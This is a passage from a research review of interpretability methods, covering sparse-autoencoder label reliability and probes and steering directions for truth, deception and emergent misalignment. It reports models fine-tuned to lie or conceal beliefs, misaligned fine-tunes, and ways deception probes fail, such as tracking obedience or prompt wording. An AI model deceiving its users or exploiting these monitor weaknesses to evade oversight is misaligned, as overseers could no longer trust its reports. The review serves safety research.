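| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Labelling model (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of texts from one collection | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Changing the labelling model had much less effect than changing the texts. The ten latents with the best detection scores in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. The mean detection score for Pythia-160M did not show this variation, because it stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

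Scores can reasonably differ between collections of text, because a latent may respond to something that occurs in prose but not in code. But scores were also unreliable between two collections of general web text. The labels stayed similar on two automatic measures of meaning even when their scores varied, so much of the instability may come from the scoring, which uses only a few passages for each latent. The results combine latents of all kinds, so they do not show whether labels for abstract features are less reliable than others.

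In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to that comparison. They had labels from three language models for each of 16,384 latents from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, and calculated how closely the three labels agreed. The score is 1 if all three labels mean the same thing and 1/3 if two agree and the third is unrelated. Three interpretability researchers then inspected some of the latents, and a classifier extended each researcher's judgements to the rest.

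By this estimate, 45 to 51 percent of the latents had accurate labels. In most other cases, the researchers blamed the SAE rather than the labelling model, because they could see no pattern in the passages on which the latent fired. These percentages are rough because each researcher personally reached a final verdict on only about 100 latents, and the classifier's verdicts agreed poorly with a slower check afterwards.

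The researchers also recorded what inaccurate labels missed. One researcher found 731 latents whose labels missed a topic, tone or other contextual pattern, and only 70 whose labels missed a surface pattern such as a shared word ending. Another found more labels that missed surface patterns (1,187) than contextual ones (243). So the results do not show which kind of feature gets worse labels.

People can also overlook an abstract pattern. The labels for one latent suggested that it fired when something was missing. A researcher searched the passages for this idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. On a second look, the researcher noticed that the passages expressed it in other words, such as "citation omitted", and accepted the labels.

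### The same sentence in another language or script

If a latent's label names a meaning, the latent should fire on that meaning however it is written. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Text can be converted mechanically from one alphabet to the other without loss, so the script can change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same.

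The test used 300 sentences from news, educational texts and travel guides, each in four versions: English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. In every version, each sentence had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which made 3,600 texts. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which latents fired on the last token of each text at each of the 62 layers.

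#### Overlap between sets of latents

To compare two texts, Karne divided the number of latents that fired on both by the number that fired on at least one. If each text activates 20 latents and they share 11, the overlap is 11/29, or 0.38. The average overlaps across layers were:

| What differs between the two texts | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English sentence and paraphrase) | 0.63 |
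| Language, with the same script (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English sentence and Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning (English and unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase activate sets of latents that overlap three times as much as those of unrelated sentences. This overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The two sentences have little in common except their meaning, so the dictionary contains latents that respond to meaning across both languages and scripts.

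#### Where the labels fail

Karne then selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose Neuronpedia label described a meaning. The table shows how often these latents failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
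| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed the Serbian versions (averaged over the two scripts) about four times as often as the English paraphrases. At layer 16, the ratio was 1.4. The ratio between the miss rates for the two scripts also grew with depth, from about 1 to 1.35. Karne suspects the training data are responsible, because Serbian is rare on the web compared with English and Russian, and most Serbian web text is in the Latin script.

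So the effect of depth depends on how the sentence is changed. Rewording an English sentence disturbed the latents less in deeper layers, while translating it into Serbian disturbed them more. The Serbian gap is probably overestimated, as Karne notes, because the selection favoured latents that work in English and Russian. The test also looked only at the last token, so it would have missed a latent that fired earlier in the Serbian sentence.

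#### Whether the label or the latent is at fault

The miss rate depends only on whether a latent fires, not on how its label is worded. When Karne dropped the requirement that the label name a meaning, the results were statistically indistinguishable. Labels from two language models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, also led to nearly the same ratios between the scripts. The change from English to Serbian therefore affects the latent's firing, and the label fails to indicate this. Agreement between labelling models doesn't guard against this failure, because both were given the same passages, those that activate the latent most strongly.

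A manual check of 60 misses found a different fault. The label at least partly described the passages that activated the latent most strongly in 92 percent of cases, but the missed sentence contained the named concept in only 58 percent. One latent labeled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. The sentence is not about emergency preparedness, so the label fits the latent's failure to fire in Serbian better than its firing in English. In such cases the latent responds to something broader than its label describes, or to something different.

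Either fault would matter to someone using a latent labelled "deception" to monitor a model. The latent might fire less on deception in Serbian, or fire on English texts that contain no deception.

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, found a similar division for a single abstract property, informal language. They used words that have both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" and "sick", so that the word alone did not show whether it was slang. For English, Hebrew and Russian, they listed the 100 latents in Gemma-2-9B whose firing increased most when the word was used as slang. Only nine latents at layer 9 and ten at layer 20 were on all three lists, although fewer than one would be expected by chance. More than 200 at each layer were on only one list. Someone who labelled latents from English examples would therefore give the label "slang" to many latents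 with no special connection to slang in the other languages.

Strengthening or weakening the few shared latents changed how formal the model's output was, even in six languages that Kialy and colleagues had not used to find them. The directions of these latents were more alike at layer 20 than at layer 9.

### Testing latents for reasoning

A label can be tested by changing the words and keeping the meaning, as translation and paraphrase do, or by keeping the typical words and removing the meaning. Ma, Liang and colleagues applied both kinds of test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), using latents that a common method would identify as reasoning features. The method compares a latent's firing on worked-out solutions with its firing on ordinary text. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they took the 100 latents with the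 largest difference.

Ma and colleagues first found the words that activated each latent most, then inserted a few of them into ordinary text. If the latent represented reasoning, adding "wait" or "therefore" should have had little effect. But between 45 and 90 percent of the candidate latents, depending on the combination, activated measurably more. That range includes small effects, and Ma and colleagues counted the result from whichever of several insertion methods worked best. Still, in the 14 combinations with their main models, between 23 and 66 of the 100 candidates showed a large effect.

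For each of the 248 candidate latents that had passed this test, a language model proposed what the latent detected and then tried to disprove that interpretation. It wrote passages without reasoning that were meant to activate the latent, and paraphrases of real reasoning that were meant not to. A passage counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the latent's maximum activation on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5 percent of that maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

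The standard is strict because the search looks for a few exceptions without measuring how common they are, so a latent that followed reasoning in most ordinary texts could still fail. Ma and colleagues also point out that a network may spread its representation of reasoning over many latents, none of which would pass alone.

#### Why an SAE might prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for these results. They model the activation on a piece of reasoning as the sum of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies with the wording and the steps of the argument. The cue lies along one direction, while the varying part is spread over many. If the directions are perpendicular and the penalty on each unit of strength is λ, the SAE minimizes its loss by reducing every strength by λ/2, or to zero if the strength is less than λ/2.

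Suppose that the cue has length 3, and that the varying part also has length 3 but is spread evenly over 100 directions, with a strength of 0.3 along each. With λ = 1, the results are

cue: 3 − 0.5 = 2.5

each of the other 100 directions: 0.3 is less than 0.5, so the strength becomes 0

The cue survives almost intact and the rest disappears, although both were equally large. Ma and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected surviving part of the variation shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. They assume a fixed dictionary with perpendicular directions, and a real SAE might learn other directions that capture more of the variation.

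If the argument holds for real SAEs, a latent can be stable even though its label is wrong. A latent for the word "wait" might well recur in every dictionary because its target is regular and frequent, but the label "reflection" would be wrong each time.

### Measuring how much context a latent uses

Tests like these depend on a language model to invent counterexamples. Lin and colleagues need no such help for their measure of how widely the influence on a latent is spread, *feature nonlocality*, which they calculate directly from the network. Take a latent that fires with strength z on the last of T tokens, and let xₜ be the initial list of numbers for token t. The token's influence is

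Jₜ = ‖∂z/∂xₜ‖²

which is large if a small change to that token would change z a great deal. Dividing by the total gives each token's share of the influence, and the nonlocality H is the entropy of the shares:

pₜ = Jₜ / (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_T)

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_T log₂ p_T)

If a single token has all the influence, H is 0. If three tokens have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4,

H = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits

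Lin and colleagues usually average H over the 32 cases where the latent fires most strongly. Each case has 128 tokens of text, so the maximum is log₂ 128 = 7 bits. The latent for a hesitant tone in Gemma-2-2B has an average H of 5.0 bits, the same as if 32 tokens had equal influence and the rest had none.

Nonlocality measures how widely a latent draws on the text, not what the latent means. A latent that tracked unclosed brackets, for example, could draw on many tokens without being abstract in any other sense. To test how closely reach is related to abstractness, Lin and colleagues repeated Ma and colleagues' insertion test on 100 candidate reasoning latents in a version of Llama 8B trained for reasoning. Latents with higher nonlocality reacted less to inserted words, with rank correlations between −0.39 and −0.46 across four layers. When one latent that reacted strongly to inserted words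 was compared with one that depended on context, the context-dependent latent had the higher nonlocality in 73 to 84 percent of pairs. Nonlocality correlated more weakly with resistance to paraphrase, at 0.27.

Labels were a poor guide to nonlocality. Lin and colleagues took six latents and looked at their nearest neighbours by direction and by label. Latents with similar directions had similar nonlocality, but the nonlocality of latents with nearly identical labels varied over most of the range. This calls for caution when researchers sort latents by the words in their labels, as in the comparison of stable and unstable latents in GPT-2.

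#### Agreement across kinds of text

A latent's nonlocality depends on the texts used to measure it. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 latents in Gemma-2-2B by nonlocality on Wikipedia articles (WikiText) and again on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.92 at layer 5 to 0.82 at layer 12 and 0.73 at layer 20. At first sight, deeper latents vary more between kinds of text in how they use context.

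About half of the fall in correlation with depth comes from noise, because measurements in deeper layers are also less consistent between two halves of the same collection of texts. Averaged over three pairs of collections, the correlation fell from 0.88 at layer 5 to 0.72 at layer 20 before correcting for this noise, and from 0.89 to 0.81 after. The corrected values also fell somewhat with depth in Qwen3-8B, but in Llama-3-8B they were lowest in the middle layers.

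This comparison changes the data and keeps the SAE fixed. Researchers could also measure both nonlocality and reappearance across SAE seeds on the same latents, since testing reappearance requires several SAEs and nonlocality can be measured on any one of them. If highly nonlocal latents reappeared less often than more local latents that fire equally often, that would be more direct evidence that abstract features are unstable than either depth or the words in labels.

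#### Latents credited with recognising harmful intent

Lin and colleagues also examined latents that earlier work had adjusted to make a model better at refusing harmful requests. Many of these latents tracked position or other surface properties of the text rather than harmful intent, and they accounted for most of the improvement in refusal. A latent can therefore reliably change a behaviour without representing the concept that would seem to explain it.

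## Experiments on directions for truth, deception and misalignment

Safety researchers usually choose a concept such as truth or deception, collect examples with and without it, and look for a direction in the activations that separates the two groups, rather than relying on a dictionary to contain the feature they need. Choosing the concept first settles how to divide the activations, but the direction they find depends on the examples. Directions for misalignment recur across separate fine-tunes of one model, but a direction for deception found with one set of examples often fails on another.

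### How to find and test a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and average (5, 2) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The difference is (4, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. A new statement with the activation (4, 7) has a value of 4 along this direction, which is closer to 5 than to 1, so the method classifies it as true. A trained probe also separates true statements from false ones, but it fits its weights to the individual examples, usually by logistic regression, so it can account for how much the activations vary.

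Deception is often not visible in the words alone, so researchers put the same text after two instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, and attribute the difference in activations to the instruction.

A direction should then work on new kinds of data. The usual score is the AUROC, the share of pairs (one true statement and one false) in which the true one scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the direction ranks the statements backwards. Researchers also intervene on the network, either by adding a multiple of the direction d to an activation h, which they call steering, or by removing the direction:

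steering: h + αd

removal: h − (h · d)d

In the example, steering with α = 2 changes (4, 7) to (6, 7), and removing the direction changes it to (0, 7). If the model's behaviour changes as expected, the direction influences that behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

Neither test can show that the direction is unique or that it represents the intended concept. For example, if the true training statements were longer than the false ones, the direction would partly measure length.

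### Truth across wording, layers and tasks

The first claims of a general truth direction were based on simple factual statements. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found directions that separated true from false statements across topics and sentence structures. Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that some earlier classifiers failed on negated statements. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained such failures with two directions, one that tracks truth however a statement is phrased and one that reverses under negation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi note in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that the earlier work examined only particular layers. They trained a separate probe at every layer of four small Llama and Gemma models.

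In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. A direction that tracks only whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way, because "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true although the two do not belong together. By the middle layers, the probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

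The two directions that Bürger and colleagues described changed in relative strength over the same range. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general one about 10 percent. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33 percent, and in later layers the general direction explained more. For simple facts, probes from late layers also pointed in more similar directions than probes from early ones. So the deeper feature is more stable here, as in GPT-2's dictionaries, although these tests changed the wording of the statement and not the seed of an SAE.

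Other changes did alter the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probes for simple facts were almost at right angles to those trained without the question. Differently worded questions gave closely aligned probes, so the shift came from asking the model to judge the statement at all, rather than from the wording of the question.

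Harder statements were a greater problem. On claims such as "exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82, but one trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers. The probes may therefore have failed because the models never computed whether the claims were true. This cannot fully explain the result on five-city lists, because a different probe did much better on the same activations.

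The failures on negation may depend more on the language model than on the type of probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed this explanation and tested it on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper found that probes transferred well across simple logical changes to a statement but less well to general-knowledge questions.

### More than one direction for truth

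Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of truths in Llama 3.3 70B. They used five kinds of statement, which were true or false by definition, empirically, logically, ethically or within a work of fiction. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on, and probes transferred well among all five.

They failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a *true* statement goes against what the user expects and counts as the lie. But a single probe trained on all the data sets did well on each, so a common direction existed that the narrower training sets had not been enough to identify.

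Ying and colleagues removed this common direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first five directions were perpendicular to each other, and each separated truth from falsehood with high accuracy in every domain. After removing these and others that only some domains shared, the researchers could still find directions that worked well in one domain and hardly better than chance elsewhere. Truth can therefore be read from many directions, some more general than others, and a probe trained on one data set will return some mixture of them. Two research groups could find different truth directions in the same model that both work well.

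Part of the difference may be harmless. Probe A with the weights (1, 1) and probe B with the weights (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. But if the first number in the activations varies ten times as much as the second, the two probes will rank almost everything in the same order. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the cosine by how the activations vary:

cos(A, B) = AᵀΣB / √(AᵀΣA × BᵀΣB)

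where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. In the example, with variances of 100 and 1, this gives

(100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98

Across pairs of data sets, the weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The same caution about the ordinary cosine may apply to comparisons of SAE encoders, which also read from activations, though Ying and colleagues did not test this.

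The best directions for detection are not necessarily the ones the model uses. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B along domain-specific directions and the general direction while it chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to factual questions. The domain-specific directions moved the model towards the correct answer on average, and the general direction moved it away. The effects were small, and testing on factual questions favours directions found on facts.

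Later training also changed how the kinds of truth relate to each other. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying before chat training and 0.62 after it.

### What deception probes respond to

A common method for training a deception probe comes from a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the same factual statement follows in both cases. The probe learns to distinguish the two prompts using the activations on all but the last five tokens of the statement, so that it cannot rely on whether the statement is true.

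In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompts, the statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the prompts explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7 percent and the statements 2.5 percent. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0 percent.

Natarajan and colleagues then tested probes trained with different prompt wordings on ten collections of deceptive and honest answers. The original wording had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each collection from prompts about specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, raised the average to 0.797. This is an upper limit, because they chose each wording after seeing its score. The largest gain was on questions where the model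 contradicts facts it has learned when the situation puts pressure on it. The original probe scored 0.374 on these questions, worse than guessing, while one trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

Probes trained and tested on the same collection scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So in those nine, something in the activations separates deceptive from honest answers almost perfectly, but it may differ between collections, and in some it may have little to do with deception.

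#### Separating truth from obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified one of the things that probes pick up instead. They had three language models answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as false if it contradicted what the model says by default.

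In the first test, each answer came after the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could do well just by recognising the character's prompt. In the second, both the true and the false answer came after the character's prompt. In the third, truth conflicted with following instructions. The model was told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. The table shows the AUROC of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

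| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
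| The same, plus facts that break an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes come from earlier work or adapt it. On the last test, all of them usually ranked the obedient falsehood above the disobedient truth. In their training data, the honest answer had usually also been the obedient one. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the fifth probe partly on cases in which the prompt demands a wrong answer, so the honest answer is the disobedient one. Its perfect score on the last test is therefore unsurprising. Its scores on the characters are better evidence because its training data contained no such characters.

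All five probes read activations from the same network and differed mainly in their training data. Their failures therefore show that a search for a stable representation of truth can easily find something else, but not that the network lacks one. Other confusions probably remain, because in Gemma 4 31B the follow-up probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt.

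Researchers also have no agreed labels for deception against which to test a direction. When a prompt asks for falsehoods, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie, while von Klinski and colleagues count a false one, so no probe could match both sets of labels.

#### From prompted lies to trained lies

Models tell most of these lies because they are prompted to. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared them with lies that come from training. They fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. They checked that the models held such beliefs by reading their written reasoning and testing them on other tasks. One model used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, then denied knowing the user's gender.

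On prompted lies, the detectors' median accuracy on the original models was between 0.81 and 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. On the trained lies, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 for detectors that use activations or output probabilities. A language model that read the written reasoning still reached 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues also corrected an influential result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported catching at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with false alarms on 1 percent of honest ones. Fixing an error in how the code set the threshold lowered the figure to 73.2 percent.

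Trained lies differ from prompted ones in several ways, including the model's weights, its reason for lying and the subject of the lie, so we cannot tell from the drop in accuracy which of these the direction depends on. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) similarly compared probes trained on deception that a prompt requests with probes trained on deception that arises without a request. It found that success at detecting deception does not always coincide with success at controlling it.

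### The variety of deceptive behaviour

One reason why probes transfer poorly may be that "deception" covers behaviours with little in common. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, built five situations in which a language model gains from misleading someone, though no prompt tells it to:

- In a card game, a player puts cards face down and may announce the wrong rank.
- A guide who is paid for each instruction may send someone through a maze by a longer route.
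- An adviser on commission may recommend the investment that is worst for the client.
- A car seller may hide or play down known defects.
- A job candidate may claim a better competing offer than the real one.

The first and last involve a plain falsehood. The guide and the adviser can mislead without stating anything false, and the seller can mislead by omission. The definitions are mechanical, so they are consistent but not always accurate. For example, any move off the shortest route counts as deceptive, even if the model misread the maze.

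Merrill and Srivastava looked for the sentence in the model's reasoning at which a deceptive outcome suddenly becomes much more likely. Predictors based on words transferred poorly from four of the five situations to the fifth, while those based on how the model's attention shifts from sentence to sentence transferred better. They also found small groups of attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention), under 10 percent of the total, that reduced deception in situations not used to select them. The situations therefore shared a pattern in how the model reaches a decision, which a probe trained on finished statements is not designed to find.

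Most tests cover a much narrower range. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks for misleading output. All 50 tested for made-up content, nine tested for omissions, and only three touched on true but misleading statements. A direction that transfers between several of these benchmarks may therefore still be specific to false statements.

#### Deception features in a dictionary

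Learned dictionaries divide deception into even finer parts. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) applied transcoders to the small model Qwen3-4B. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict a multi-layer perceptron's output from its input. In each of 100 prompts, the researchers gave the model a secret word and an instruction to keep it hidden, and a user then asked for the word. They counted the answer as deceptive if the model did not reveal it.

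The researchers started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompt, traced which latents they influenced, and kept those that changed the model's answer when steered. Their list has 112 entries, from layer 0 to layer 31. These are some of the latents that occurred in the most prompts:

| Label | Layer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Obscuring information | 23 | 95 |
| Negation and inability | 23 | 91 |
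| Secrets/confidentiality | 8 | 86 |
| Hide/hidden | 26 | 78 |
| Data privacy | 29 | 63 |

Only two of the 112 labels mention deception, and dozens are "secret" or a close variant. One latent in layer 8 appears three times, as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality". Two others appear twice, so the list contains 108 different latents.

Weakening the ten most common latents made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Strengthening them had less predictable effects. It made the model withhold the word in 21 percent of the cases where it had revealed it, but also reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it. Two latents, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", accounted for most of the effect. Weakening this pair alone made the model reveal the word every time, compared with 45.8 percent of the time for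 control groups.

These latents clearly influence whether the model keeps a secret. But keeping a password secret on request is not deception in the usual sense, and a search that starts from the word "hidden" will tend to find latents for that word and related ones. Lim, Leow and Chia acknowledge that their manual selection may be biased and that they could not repeat the experiment with another set of transcoders. It is therefore unknown whether a retrained dictionary would contain the same latents.

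### Emergent misalignment

The best case for a stable abstract feature comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When the training examples presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model had therefore generalised something about the kind of author who would write such code, rather than the code itself.

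*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to look for latents that cause misalignment in GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code or on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. They ranked the latents by how much more strongly they fired after fine-tuning, then steered the original model with the top 1,000. Ten latents caused the most misalignment, and weakening them in the misaligned copies reduced it.

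The strongest of the ten, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, fires on speech by morally dubious characters. The increase in its firing separated all the misaligned copies from all the aligned ones, whatever subject they had been trained on. Its firing also rose when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although those copies did not yet show misalignment on the standard questions. The latent is abstract in how it fires as well as in its label, because latents of this kind tend to stay active over long passages, on words with no obvious link to the concept.

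However, this latent did not account for all of the misalignment. Many of the other nine latents concern sarcasm. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate latents for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Strengthening the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but not make more factual errors, whereas strengthening a latent for satire did produce factual errors. Wang and colleagues also used the same SAE throughout, so they showed that one latent responds consistently to different fine-tunes but did not test whether an SAE trained from another seed would contain it. The latents that disappear when an SAE is retrained are often rare ones.

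#### One direction in several fine-tunes

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) reported that different misaligned fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B share a direction, and that a direction taken from one fine-tune can suppress misalignment in others. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared three fine-tunes of the same model, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. The shifts in their activations had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

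Nadaf also found the relevant directions *before* any fine-tuning. The original model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. For each of four subjects, the differences in activation gave a region of four dimensions. The experiments then tested the region these had in common:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
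|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the region removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random region removed | 27.5% |
| Original model with the region added, at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

The region is therefore enough to cause misalignment, and the model does not become misaligned if it cannot use the region during training. But removing the region during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the intervention may have prevented it from playing any bad character. Removing the region only after fine-tuning eliminated 36 percent of the misalignment. Either the rest arises in other ways, or removal is less effective at that stage.

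Nadaf compared how much the regions that distinguish reckless from careful speakers vary between subjects such as medicine and code. They overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means identical. Regions found in the same way for differences in style, such as formal and casual wording, overlapped by 0.801, so the more abstract feature varied more with the subject. Nadaf warns that this gap is partly built into the comparison, because formal language looks much the same in every subject. Recklessness takes a different form in medicine and in code, as one would expect of a more abstract property. Even so, the overlap of 0.513 was several hundred times what random regions would have.

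#### Before and after fine-tuning

A direction from the original model can still work after the model has become misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) extracted a direction for honesty from Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and then steered it with that direction. Fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent, and steering lowered it to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent, depending on the method. Steering also made the model more honest on a standard test than it had been before fine-tuning.

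Steering can succeed with a direction that is only roughly right, so the paper's evidence is too weak to establish its conclusion that misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction. If the true direction had rotated by 45 degrees, the old one would still have 71 percent of its length along the new one.

### One model or many

Fine-tunes of one model can agree more easily than independently trained networks because they start from the same weights. If those weights already contain a direction for reckless speakers, every fine-tune can strengthen it, so their agreement is weak evidence that another model has a similar direction. The same problem affected archetypal SAEs, which agreed partly because they had started from the same point.

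The finding does recur in other models in a looser sense. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with SAEs on four open-weight models. Misaligned fine-tuning again strengthened latents related to sarcasm and deception, as well as manipulation and the characters people use to get around a model's rules. Steering with single latents produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Most language models learn from such stories, which would explain why similar features appear in different models. But the features match only in their verbal descriptions, which are a loose standard, and each model has its own latents and directions.

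*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a difference-of-means direction in each of four model families after fine-tuning on insecure code. The directions separated aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6 percent accuracy. Subtracting them reduced "code spillover" on prompts unrelated to coding by 21 to 51 percentage points, while adding them to the original models had little effect. Code spillover is a much more superficial change than malice, so the study is better evidence that the method works on several models than that the models share an abstract feature.

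Even within one model, a direction may work only in part of the network. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) caused misalignment in several models by adding the average difference between fine-tuned and original activations. In Qwen3.5-27B, the same approach had almost no effect at layers 24 and 25. Moderate steering produced the most misalignment, and stronger steering produced nonsense.

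Different directions can also have similar effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models towards written reasoning that reflects how they reached an answer. In Gemma-3 12B, directions found on two sets of questions, and on all the sets pooled, had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other. A direction found on another set aligned with none of them but still worked on one of the other sets. It came from layer 3, much earlier than a typical steering layer. Directions from distant layers can differ even if they lead to the same later computation, so the model may not represent faithful reasoning twice. Neither a shared effect on behaviour nor a low cosine is therefore enough to decide whether two experiments have found the same feature.

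## Whether a goal or an intention has a single correct description

When a deception probe fails on new examples, the fault may lie in the concept of deception, although researchers usually look for it in the probe or its training data. Whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the speaker believed and wanted, and one answer can fit several combinations of beliefs and goals. If nothing about the model favours one combination, two careful research groups could label the same answers differently, and better probes or dictionaries would not resolve the disagreement.

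### Attributing beliefs and goals together

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have such examples for *strategic* deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

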